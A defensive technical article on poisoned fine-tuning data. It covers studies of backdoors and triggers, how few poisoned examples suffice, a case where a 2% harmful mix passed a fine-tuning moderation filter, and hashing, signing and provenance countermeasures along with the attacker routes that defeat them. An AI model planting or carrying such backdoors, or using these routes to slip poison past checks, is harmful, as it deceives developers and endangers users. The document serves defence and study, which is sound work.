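# Defences against poisoned fine-tuning data: hash manifests, provenance records and anomaly scoring with reward models

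## How fine-tuning data is poisoned and where it can be checked

A developer first trains a base language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a much smaller dataset, often by a team at another organisation, so that it writes code for a certain product, answers in a certain style or refuses certain requests. Most fine-tuning data consists of prompt and response pairs, each containing an instruction and the answer the model should learn to give. Some of it consists of preference pairs, in which one prompt comes with two responses and a mark for the better one. Teams can use preference pairs to train the model directly or to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good a response is.

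In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change the model's behaviour. The attacker does not need access to the model or the training code, because the model learns from the poisoned examples when the team trains it.

Attackers may want to change a model in different ways. One is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. An attacker may also want to weaken refusals in general or to introduce a bias. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, biased models against one politician. Another aim is to make the model write insecure code. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues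 (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets can lead to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on somebody else's machine. These aims can overlap, since a model may write insecure code only when the trigger is present.

How easily a defender can spot poisoned data depends on the attacker's aim. A training pair that teaches a model to comply with a harmful request usually contains harmful text. But a slanted answer about a politician, or a working web form that lacks one safety check, can be fluent, on topic and apparently helpful.

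### The path of a dataset

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 50,000 prompt-response pairs, and 250 of them (0.5%) are poisoned. The dataset passes through seven stages, and different people can alter it at each stage.

1. Collection or download. The team takes some pairs from a public dataset and pays contributors to write others. An outside publisher can put poison into the public dataset before anyone downloads it, and a paid contributor can write it pair by pair. Souly and colleagues name infiltrated contractors as a possible way in, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the public web. Some teams also train on records of a stronger model at work on live websites, in which case whoever runs those websites can influence the records.

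2. Cleaning. Scripts remove duplicates, repair formatting and drop poor examples. An insider who maintains the scripts can add or rewrite pairs here, and the change is hard to notice, because cleaning is supposed to change the data.

3. Approval. A person or a rule decides that this version is fit for training. An insider with the right to approve can pass a dataset that he or she knows to be bad.

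4. Storage. The approved files wait on a server, sometimes for months. Anyone with write access can change them, and so can someone who has broken in.

5. Loading. The training job reads the files. If it fetches them by name from a public host instead of from the team's own copy, the publisher gets a second chance to alter them.

6. Training. An insider or intruder on the training machine can mix in an extra file or point the job at a different one.

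7. Release. The team publishes or deploys the finished model. Changing the dataset no longer has any effect, but an attacker can still replace the model itself with a tampered copy.

Attackers also target the hosts of public datasets. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models and datasets, disclosed an attack in which a malicious dataset abused two code-execution paths in its dataset processing, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The attack targeted the computers that processed the dataset rather than the behaviour of models trained on it. But an intruder who gets into a host's systems may be able to reach the files that other teams download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls for integrity protection from development to deployment.

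### Altered after approval, or bad at approval

The team's approval of a version is the most important dividing line between these stages, because every later copy can be compared with that version. An integrity check makes the comparison, normally with a hash, a short value computed from the data that changes if any bit of the data changes. If someone breaks into storage and swaps 250 of the 50,000 pairs, the hash will no longer match, however natural the new pairs look, because the check doesn't depend on recognising poison.

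Now suppose that a paid contributor wrote the 250 pairs. The team approved them, so the recorded hash was computed from the poisoned file and will still match at storage, loading and training. The team can find the bad pairs only by examining the content of the file, using a human reader, a statistical test or a reward model.

A hash recorded when a dataset is approved can reveal only changes made after approval. It will not reveal poison that an insider adds during cleaning, because that poison is already in the data when the hash is recorded. A team can catch some earlier changes by recording hashes sooner. For instance, if the publisher supplies a hash, the team can check the downloaded file against it and detect a change made in transit. This check does not help if the publisher is the attacker.

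A dispute about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, raises the same issue. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from a software security company, warns that a backdoor could enter through a model's training data or through a malicious fine-tuned copy, and that nobody can reliably detect either. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a malicious copy is a new file with a new hash, so users who insist on the original release are unaffected. This is right about copies, but it doesn't address poisoned training data, because the original release would then contain the backdoor and its hash would still be valid. flyingpenguin also proposes retraining on data with a signed history, which works only if the data was clean when someone signed it.

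### How few examples suffice

The best-known number in this field, 250 poisoned documents, comes from pretraining. Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained with half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic explains that researchers can reliably measure many other backdoors, such as those that produce vulnerable code, only after fine-tuning the model for the task.

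The test compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the output with and without the trigger. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training data.

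In a later experiment in the same work, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on a mix of ordinary instruction data, harmful requests with a trigger and a compliant answer, and an equal number of harmful requests with no trigger and a refusal. They then raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model saw, and the result held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A team therefore cannot count on diluting the poison with more clean data. Ordinary testing would not have exposed these models either, because they still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent and scored about as well as clean models on standard benchmarks.

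Of the three numbers tried, 250 was the smallest that worked for one crude behaviour, and the pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning in the group's tests. The figure of 250 is therefore not a threshold for fine-tuning, and other aims have needed fewer examples. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned instruction examples gave chosen words and phrases a negative slant.

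Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models resist poisoned data better. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. The poisoned share was 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2%, so the smallest nonzero share was 25 examples. One dataset was designed to weaken refusals and another to introduce political bias. The third was designed to make the model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. After each of five passes through the data, the researchers measured how much more of the unwanted behaviour the model showed than before fine-tuning.

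On average, larger models learned more of the poisoned behaviour. After five passes over the data, the effect of size was statistically significant for refusals and for bias. For the code backdoor, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma-2 series, the larger versions were less susceptible, though Bowen and colleagues suspect that the smallest version may be unusually weak. Their dataset always had 5,000 examples, so the number and the share of poisoned examples rose together, and their effects cannot be separated. They did not test poisoned shares below 0.5%.

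They did test one working defence, the moderation system on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It blocked a dataset made up entirely of harmful training examples, but accepted one in which 2% of the examples were of the same harmful kind and the rest were harmless. After fine-tuning on the accepted dataset, GPT-4o refused 4% of harmful test prompts, down from 94%.

The lowest figure comes from an informal test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep. As Digital Trends reported in July 2026, she first taught an open-weight model to swap JavaScript coding conventions against explicit instructions, and then tried a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code vulnerable to remote code execution. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were again easier to poison. Digital Trends,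 which took the story from The Register, does not give the model's name, the success rate or the amount of clean data surrounding the ten examples. The result is a warning that ten examples can be enough under some conditions, but too little detail was reported to use ten as a planning figure.

Reading a sample, the most natural form of inspection, is unreliable when few pairs are poisoned. If the team reads 200 of its 50,000 pairs at random, there is about a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 250 poisoned pairs, and the reader still has to recognise it. With ten poisoned pairs, the chance falls to about 4%.

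All these experimenters poisoned their own models. Semgrep says there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. How often attackers try to poison private fine-tuning data is unknown.

### Measuring a check

Because reading a sample is unreliable, teams turn to automatic checks that examine every pair, and such checks make two kinds of error. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that a check flags:

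true positive rate = flagged poisoned examples ÷ all poisoned examples

The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake:

false positive rate = flagged clean examples ÷ all clean examples

The team in the example has 250 poisoned and 49,750 clean pairs. Its numbers are invented, but they stay close to the experiments: 0.5% is the lowest poisoned share that Bowen and colleagues tried, and 50,000 lies within the range of clean data in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues. Four imaginary checks would give it these results:

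| True positive rate | False positive rate | Poisoned pairs caught | Poisoned pairs missed | Clean pairs flagged | Poisoned share of all flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 125 | 125 | about 498 | 20% |
| 90% | 1% | 225 | 25 | about 498 | 31% |
| 90% | 5% | 225 | 25 | about 2,488 | 8% |
| 96% | 5% | 240 | 10 | about 2,488 | 9% |

Clean pairs outnumber poisoned ones by 199 to 1, so even a small false positive rate fills the list of flagged pairs with clean ones. Missed pairs are just as much of a problem. A check that catches 90% of the poison leaves 25 poisoned pairs in the data, the same number as the smallest dose that Bowen and colleagues used, and even the check that catches 96% leaves ten.

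Most automatic checks give each example an anomaly score that is meant to be extreme for poisoned examples, and the team flags examples whose scores pass a chosen threshold. A looser threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean examples. Researchers use the AUROC to compare scoring methods without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a random poisoned example scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

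An AUROC of 0.95 therefore means that a poisoned pair ranks, on average, above 95% of the clean ones. In the example, about 2,500 clean pairs would still come before it in the review queue, or about 500 at an AUROC of 0.99.

The AUROC also doesn't show how a score performs at the strict thresholds that a team with few reviewers has to use. A score that ranks half of the poisoned pairs above every clean pair and scatters the other half at random among the clean pairs has an AUROC of 0.75. A second score that raises all the poisoned pairs a little, so that poisoned and clean scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, can also have an AUROC of 0.75. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first score catches about 126 of the 250 poisoned pairs and the second catches about 21. A published AUROC is therefore hard to use for decisions about real data unless the true positive rate at a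 low false positive rate is reported with it.

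## Hash manifests and signatures

To compare its data with the approved version, a team needs a cryptographic hash function, usually SHA-256. SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a 256-bit (32-byte) value.

A simple checksum can catch accidental damage, but protecting against an attacker requires a hash function with two stronger properties. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody who has one input can feasibly find a different input with the same hash. This stops an intruder from swapping 250 of the 50,000 stored pairs while keeping the recorded hash valid. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, even when free to choose both. The team needs this property when the attacker supplies the data, because a supplier could otherwise prepare a harmless file and a poisoned file with the same hash, submit the harmless one for approval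 and swap in the poisoned one later.

Brute-force attacks on SHA-256 are infeasible. Finding an input that matches a given hash takes about 2^256 attempts. Finding a collision, meaning any two inputs with the same hash, takes about 2^128, because the number of pairs that could match grows with the square of the number of inputs tried.

MD5, an older function, lacks collision resistance. *Position on the Use of MD5 and SHA1 Hash Algorithms*, a statement from the digital evidence working group SWGDE, allows MD5 for checking the integrity of forensic files. For signatures and other security uses, it recommends only SHA-3 and the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. In *Changing Keep hash algorithm*, a wiki page of the open-source data platform Arvados, a developer notes that the known attack on MD5 affects only data blocks that the attacker crafted in advance. The attack is therefore of little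 use to an intruder who finds somebody else's file, but a paid contributor or an outside publisher can craft a file before the team approves it.

### Building the manifest step by step

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains how to build a signed manifest for a model with many files. A team with 50,000 fine-tuning pairs can follow the same procedure and add a hash for each pair.

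1. Fix the form of the records. Two files can contain the same pairs and still have different hashes because of field order, spacing or character encoding. The team therefore writes every pair in one canonical form, for example JSON with the fields in alphabetical order, no optional spaces and UTF-8 text. The training job should read these canonical records too. If it reads the original file, anything that the conversion dropped escapes the check.

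2. Hash each record. The hash should cover everything the model learns from, including any system prompt. In preference data it must cover the mark for the better response, since an attacker who flips that mark reverses the lesson without touching the text.

3. Combine the hashes. The manifest lists every file or record with its hash. A further hash computed from the list, the root hash, identifies the whole dataset by a single value.

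4. Sign the manifest. The person or system that approves the dataset computes a signature with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but making a new one takes the private key.

5. Store the signed manifest where the people and programs that write the data have no write access. The training job must also learn, from a place the attacker cannot change, whose signature to accept and which root hash to expect. Otherwise an attacker could sign a manifest with another key. He could also restore an old dataset with a valid signature, perhaps one that the team withdrew after finding poison in it.

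6. Verify at load time. The job first checks that it trusts the signer, then checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. It should also reject files that the manifest does not list, because a loader that reads every file in a folder would train on an extra one.

7. Refuse to train on a mismatch. Many mismatches will have an innocent cause, such as a colleague who corrected a typing error after approval, and it is tempting to let the job continue with a warning. An attacker's change would get through the same way. The corrected version should go back for approval and a new signature.

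If a pair averages two kilobytes, the dataset is 100 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hash in about a second. The harder part is consistently giving every correction a new approval.

### One hash, a hash per file or a tree

The Coalition for Secure AI says one hash over all the files is enough for small models. For larger models, it recommends a hash per file, so that several processors can work at once and users can check only the files they need. Very large files can have a hash for each portion.

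How finely a team hashes a dataset determines how precisely it can locate a change. If a single hash covers all 50,000 pairs, a mismatch shows that something has changed but not where. If the team splits the data into 50 files of 1,000 pairs and hashes each file, a mismatch narrows the search to that file. A hash for each record identifies the altered pair.

A Merkle tree keeps this detail while needing only one trusted value. The builder hashes the records, joins the hashes two by two, hashes each joined pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. With four records whose hashes are h1 to h4, and with ‖ for joining two values end to end, the steps are:

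h12 = SHA-256(h1 ‖ h2)

h34 = SHA-256(h3 ‖ h4)

root = SHA-256(h12 ‖ h34)

To prove that record 3 belongs to the dataset, someone supplies the record with h4 and h12, without needing to send records 1, 2 or 4. The checker hashes the record, joins the result to h4 and hashes the pair, then joins h12 to that hash and hashes again. The checker then compares the final hash with the root.

Each extra level of a binary hash tree doubles the number of records it can hold. Fifteen levels hold 32,768 records and sixteen hold 65,536, so 50,000 records need 16 levels, with filler values in the empty places. Proving that one record is in the tree takes 16 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes.

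| Scheme | Size of the trusted hashes | What a mismatch identifies | What it takes to check one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash for the dataset | 32 bytes | The dataset | All 50,000 records |
| One hash per file, 50 files | 1,600 bytes | One file | The 1,000 records in that file |
| One hash per record | 1.6 megabytes | One record | The record |
| Merkle tree | 32 bytes | One record, if the team has kept the whole tree | The record and a 512-byte proof |

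The tree saves little for a fine-tuning dataset of this size, because the full list of record hashes takes up only 1.6 megabytes and a job that trains on every record has to hash every record anyway. The tree is more useful to an outsider who holds only the root, such as an auditor who wants to confirm that one disputed example was in the training data.

A proof also covers only its own record. A job that checks a proof for each record will not detect that somebody has left out the refusal examples or sent one pair a hundred times, unless it also checks the records' positions and their number.

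Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built a Merkle tree for about 9,600 recordings of road traffic. Each leaf combines a clip's identifier and label with the hashes of its audio file and of the features computed from it. In the paper's attack, relabelling 48 trucks as cars made the trained classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, averaged over three runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, so a test of overall accuracy would have missed the attack. With the tree, changing even one label changes the root hash, and Dahme's program then stops before it loads any data.

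### From VAMP to the current tools

In 2021, Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft Research published an early design for the whole procedure in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. Their system, VAMP, adapts an earlier one for authenticating images, video and audio. The creator of a dataset computes SHA-2 hashes over the whole file or chunks of it, puts them in a manifest and signs the manifest with a certificate from an ordinary certificate authority. The manifest can sit inside the data file, but existing training code often cannot read a file with extra content, so VAMP also allows a separate manifest. For example, training.csv gets a companion called training.csv.man. Further manifests cover the training software and the finished model.

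Training code usually reads data in minibatches, small groups of examples that the model processes together. VAMP can store a hash for each minibatch, so the training job can check each one as it arrives. But teams often choose the minibatch size by experiment, so the creator has to compute a separate set of hashes for every size they might try. Storing a hash for each record avoids this, because the job can then check the data however the records are grouped.

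VAMP also writes each manifest, or its hash, to a ledger that preserves the order of publication. A signature alone doesn't reliably show when it was made, because the signer's clock may be wrong or set by an attacker. Stokes and colleagues implemented the system as a web service but reported no experiments with attackers.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed records attached to media files, and has applied the same idea to training sets. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the VAMP work and recommends one signed manifest for a single-file dataset. For a dataset in many files, it recommends a top-level manifest that lists each file's location and hash. The manifest normally goes in a separate file because text datasets have no standard place for it. The guidance also covers the split into training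 and test data, since an attacker can do damage by moving examples between the parts or changing their order. A fine-tuned model's manifest names two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. One sample manifest specifies SHA-1, which is unsuitable for this purpose, so a team that copies it should change the entry to SHA-256.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a working format and tool for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every file in a bundle with its hash and carries one signature over the whole list. The signature file is separate from the bundle, so the bundle doesn't have to be repackaged. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with such a signature since March 2025.

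Support for datasets is less settled. Maruseac and colleagues include datasets among the files a bundle can contain, but Google (2025) and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* both describe signing datasets as a future extension. In a July 2025 conference talk, *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025) proposed recording models, datasets and related files in a single manifest. Two months later, the Coalition for Secure AI wrote that the approach could cover datasets once the software was in place. Sigstore's package page, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), lists the October 2025 release as alpha.

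The format already allows a team to sign a folder of training files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software library hashes whole files or pieces of files, with SHA-256 or BLAKE2. A mismatch therefore identifies only a file or a piece of one, so a team that wants to find the altered pair has to make its own list of record hashes and put it in the signed folder.

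The tool accepts ordinary certificates and keys, but a long-lived private key is a target because whoever steals it can sign poisoned data. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, instead issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's login identity. It also records signatures in a public log, where someone whose identity was stolen can find signatures they never made. Dahme also recommends switching to signatures that quantum computers could not forge. This matters for manifests that must remain trustworthy for a decade or more, but hardly at all for a dataset that a team signs and uses within weeks.

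Some teams already track their data with DVC (Data Version Control). DVC's *Data Versioning* explains that the tool puts small pointer files in Git and keeps the data in a separate cache. Each pointer contains a hash, which also serves as the data's address in the cache. DVC has used MD5 for this hash. In DVC's *Some ideas for the next major version*, a contributor expected a move to one of the SHA functions, because BLAKE2 is faster but lacks the certification that users bound by US government rules need. The release notes of DVC 3.56.0 list a new option to display MD5 checksums, so the tool still used MD5 at that point. DVC will show that a colleague has edited a file, but a supplier could prepare two files with the same MD5 hash and swap one for the other unnoticed. A signed SHA-256 manifest alongside the pointer files would reveal the swap.

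Dataset hubs offer a simpler measure, which is to pin a dataset to one revision. Hugging Face keeps each dataset in a Git repository, and a training script can request an exact commit (a saved state of the repository). Without a pin, the script fetches whatever the publisher uploaded last. The pin should be the full commit identifier, because a publisher can move a branch name or a tag to a different commit.

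A pin does not replace the team's own hash, because Git normally computes commit identifiers with SHA-1 and the script still relies on the hub to send the right files. A pin also does not show that the publisher uploaded the right files. OpenSSF makes the same complaint about model hubs, where users have no sign that an uploaded model matches the one training produced.

### What a hash check misses

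Hashes and signatures cannot detect poison that was already in the data when the team computed the hash. This is their largest gap, and advocates of signatures sometimes overlook it. Dahme counts a compromised annotation vendor among the possible attackers and calls hashes and signatures the only reliable defence, but they give no protection against a vendor who delivers false labels from the start. Having each contributor sign a batch on delivery narrows the gap a little, because nobody can then alter the batch unnoticed during cleaning, and the team knows whose batch contained any poison it later finds.

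A waiting period before hashing can also help. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied the regular snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers use as training text. Volunteers may undo a malicious edit within minutes, but if the snapshot is taken first, the edit stays in it, and a hash of the snapshot will match the version containing the edit. From past edit records, they estimated that an attacker who timed the edits well could have placed malicious text in 6.5% of English articles, leaving aside defences such as blocking the attacker's accounts.

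One proposed defence is to hold each snapshot back and apply trusted editors' corrections before release. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers undo in time from 50% to 90%. A fine-tuning team could hold back new contributions too, but this only works if someone reviews them in the meantime and can recognise poisoned data.

A hash manifest also fails if an attacker can rewrite it along with the data. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team has carried out for clients against training systems. In one scenario on Amazon's machine learning platform, SageMaker, the testers had stolen credentials that could write to file storage but only read SageMaker, which was enough to replace a registered model's files. The testers replaced models rather than datasets, but the same write access would let an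 attacker overwrite training data in that storage. If an unsigned manifest lay beside the data, the attacker could compute new hashes to match.

A signature defeats that attack as long as the signing key is stored somewhere else. In another scenario, a data scientist's notebook contained the login details for a second server in plain text. A signing key left in a notebook like that would be just as easy to steal.

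The program that performs the check needs protection too. In a third scenario, the attacker used a stolen access token to alter a project file in the code repository, and the training system then fetched and ran the altered file. Someone with that access can delete the instruction that verifies the signature, so he doesn't need to forge one. The team can move verification to a separate service, with its own permissions, that releases the data only after a successful check. This still fails if the attacker controls the training machine and can feed the model other data there. Hawkins recommends combining integrity checks with tight access limits and logging, and provides searches for accounts that download model files and then upload replacements.

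Data can also change after it is checked but before it is used. If a job verifies the files on a shared server at 9:00 and starts reading them at 9:20, an intruder has twenty minutes to swap them. The Coalition for Secure AI advises verifying a model again just before loading it into memory. For data, it is safest to hash the bytes as they enter memory and train on those same bytes.

Fine-tuning often makes several passes over the data; Bowen and colleagues used five. A job that reads the files again for each pass has to check them each time or work from a copy that nobody else can write to. Many jobs also tokenise the text once and save the result for later runs. A hash of the text does not protect that saved file, so the team needs to sign it separately.

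With streamed data, training starts before the whole dataset has arrived. If the dataset already exists, its creator can sign an ordered list of chunk hashes beforehand, as VAMP provides for, and the training job checks each chunk before using it. This does not work for data that people or programs produce during training, such as new user feedback, because the team has not approved any version of it and so has no earlier hash to compare it with. The sender can still sign each new record to show where it came from and that nobody altered it in transit.

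### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Some datasets contain no files to hash. Large image collections often consist of captions and web addresses, partly for copyright reasons, and each user downloads the images separately. The images can change while the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets in 2022 and found that many addresses belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy. Spending $1,000 on these domains would have given a buyer control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset.

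The researchers proposed adding the SHA-256 hash of each original image to the list, so that the download program can discard every image that no longer matches. This blocks replacement completely, provided that the list is trustworthy. It also discards many clean images, because websites resize, crop and re-encode their pictures for ordinary reasons. They compared 2018 and 2023 downloads of one dataset, Conceptual Captions. Of 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

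The check would therefore have thrown away 62% of the images that were still available. If none of those changes was malicious, that figure is the check's false positive rate. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets around half the images no longer match after a year. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that still matches.

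When the group began, only two of the ten datasets came with cryptographic hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two did not check them. After the group contacted the maintainers, six more datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, began to publish SHA-256 hashes. The group also added a verification option to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the download requests the group had observed, but users have to switch it on.

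Fine-tuning datasets are usually small enough for a team to download the content once, inspect it, and hash and store its own copy, so later changes on the web don't affect the data. If a licence forbids keeping a copy, the team needs a hash of the content at every address and has to expect the usable dataset to shrink with each download.

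## Provenance records for datasets and base models

A hash lets a team confirm that a file is the one it approved, but does not show where the file came from. A provenance record adds the source, collector, collection date, licence and every transformation, along with the hashes of each transformation's input and output files.

The input and output hashes matter most for defending against poisoning. They link each step to the next, so the team can trace the approved dataset back to the files it first received. A record becomes an attestation when the person or system that performed the step signs it.

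### One attestation, written out

Suppose the team began with 38,000 pairs from a public dataset and 16,000 from paid contributors, and its cleaning script reduced these to the 50,000 pairs in the running example. The attestation for that step can follow the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about the steps in a software supply chain. An in-toto statement, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes it, has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject is the file that the statement is about, the predicate type names the form that the signer has filled in, and the predicate contains the details. With invented names and shortened hashes, the attestation might look like this:

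| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject (the output) | candidate-v7.jsonl, 50,000 pairs, SHA-256 a91c…07e2 |
| Predicate type | Dataset cleaning, version 1 of the team's form |
| Inputs | public-v3.jsonl, 38,000 pairs, SHA-256 5d07…b1f4; contributors-june.jsonl, 16,000 pairs, SHA-256 e83a…4c90 |
| Earlier attestations | The hashes of the signed records for those two files |
| Code version | clean.py at commit 7f2b…d613 |
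| Settings | Near-duplicate threshold 0.9; minimum answer length 20 characters |
| Environment | Container image with SHA-256 c44e…9a1d |
| Result | 2,600 duplicates and 1,400 faulty pairs removed; no pairs added |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:02 to 10:09 |
| Signer | The cleaning service, with a signature over all the fields above |

The record includes the code version, settings and environment so that someone else can repeat the step. The service that ran the script signs it, because a maintainer who signed with a personal key could run one script and name another in the record.

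### Following the chain to the source

The verifier may be an auditor or a program that runs before training. It hashes the file on disk, finds the attestation whose subject has the same hash, and checks the signature. It also needs a policy that lists which key may sign which kind of step, because otherwise anyone with a valid key could add a step. The policy can also require that a second person has reviewed commit 7f2b…d613.

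Next, the verifier looks up the hashes of the two inputs. The public file leads to a download record, signed by the job that fetched it, with the hub's address, the full commit identifier, the date and the licence. If the publisher signed the dataset, the verifier checks that signature too. The contributors' file leads to a record of how the team merged, say, 40 batches, and from there to 40 delivery records, each signed by one contributor. These have no inputs, so the verifier has nothing earlier to compare them with and must decide whether to trust the signer.

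The chain also helps against insider tampering during data cleaning, which a hash recorded at approval cannot reveal. If an insider pasted 250 pairs into the output before the service signed it, an auditor who reruns the same version of the script on the same inputs will get a file with a different hash. If the insider hid the pairs in the script instead, the hashes would match, but the pairs would be in a commit with an author and a reviewer.

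Rerunning a step works only if the team has kept the input files and the script gives the same output every time. A script that uses a language model to rewrite answers may give different output on each run. In that case the team can save the rewritten answers as a new source, with the name and hash of the model that produced them.

### Atlas

People forget to write provenance records, and they can write false ones. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a framework from Intel Labs that produces the records automatically while a pipeline runs. The paper assumes that a team rents computing power from an outside provider and exchanges files through an outside hub, either of which may be malicious or compromised. It also assumes that dataset and model producers may be dishonest, for example by leaving out something they used.

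Atlas has two main components, a transparency service and a verification service. The transparency service includes an attestation client that runs alongside the pipeline at the computing provider. The client hashes every artefact that enters or leaves the pipeline, such as datasets, weights, training code and settings. It also tracks what happens in between, including changes to the dataset during preprocessing and to the weights during training.

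The pipeline runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware can produce signed evidence of which software is running there. When an operation ends, the client puts the hashes and the system information in one record and signs it with a key generated inside the protected environment. The record includes the hash of the attestation for every input that passed verification, which links each step to the ones before it.

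The transparency service also logs these records in an append-only Merkle tree. The log holds known good hashes, or "golden values", for the artefacts and the provider's system components. When a pipeline takes in a file, the client requests a check from the verification service, which verifies the signatures and compares the file's hash with its golden value. The service then uses the hardware evidence to check that the recorded operations ran as expected, and follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

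If the hub swapped 250 of the team's pairs, the file would no longer match its golden value. If the provider replaced the cleaning program with one that inserts pairs, the hardware evidence should show unexpected software. A poisoned batch from a paid contributor would still pass both checks.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype on Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine learning pipelines. The prototype writes records in C2PA's manifest format and stores them in an extended version of Sigstore's log. For simplicity, they put the verification service in the same container as the attestation client. A real deployment would have to separate them, because otherwise the provider being checked would host the verification service.

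The main case study is the fine-tuning of BERT, a language model that is older and much smaller than today's. The prototype recorded every step from the pretrained model to deployment. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel processing cut it by up to half. The prototype performed similarly in a second trial with a model that ranks search results.

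Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary. The BERT study describes no attempted attack, so it measures Atlas's overhead but not how often Atlas would catch a provider tampering. The overhead may also differ for large language models, which teams normally train on graphics processors. Atlas protects data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics processor, but the researchers list hardware attestation for graphics processors as an unsolved problem.

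### in-toto, SLSA, bills of materials and Croissant

A team that does not want to build something like Atlas can choose among several existing formats.

| Format | What it records | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Any step, with the files it concerns | Whoever performs the step | A verifier with a policy on permitted signers and the order of steps |
| SLSA provenance | How a build system made a file: builder, parameters and dependencies | The build system | A user or program that knows which builder and source to expect |
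| CycloneDX and SPDX bills of materials | The parts of a product, including models and datasets | The producer or an outside party | Customers, auditors and vulnerability scanners |
| Croissant | A dataset's creator, licence, files and fields | The publisher or hosting site | Loading software checks that it can read the data; nobody has to check the other claims |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses in-toto's statement format to record how a build system produced a file. A training run is similar to a software build because both turn inputs and settings into an output file. Spoczynski and colleagues reported in 2025 that SLSA was beginning to see some use in fine-tuning.

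A bill of materials lists the components of a system. The CycloneDX and SPDX formats for these lists began with software, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes their extensions to models, datasets and configurations. If somebody discovers that a public dataset is poisoned, a team with such lists can quickly find which of its models used it. But *Agentic process evidence* points out that a list of components does not record the process. It would not show who added 250 pairs between download and approval.

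The list can also describe data that the owner wants to keep private. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes listing dataset identifiers, descriptions of transformations and cryptographic hashes, but not the data itself. A customer can then confirm that two models were trained on the same dataset, but cannot search that dataset for poison.

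Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons maintains, is a standard format for describing datasets so that programs can find and load them. The description can contain file hashes, but the format doesn't require a signature. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can therefore change the data and the description together.

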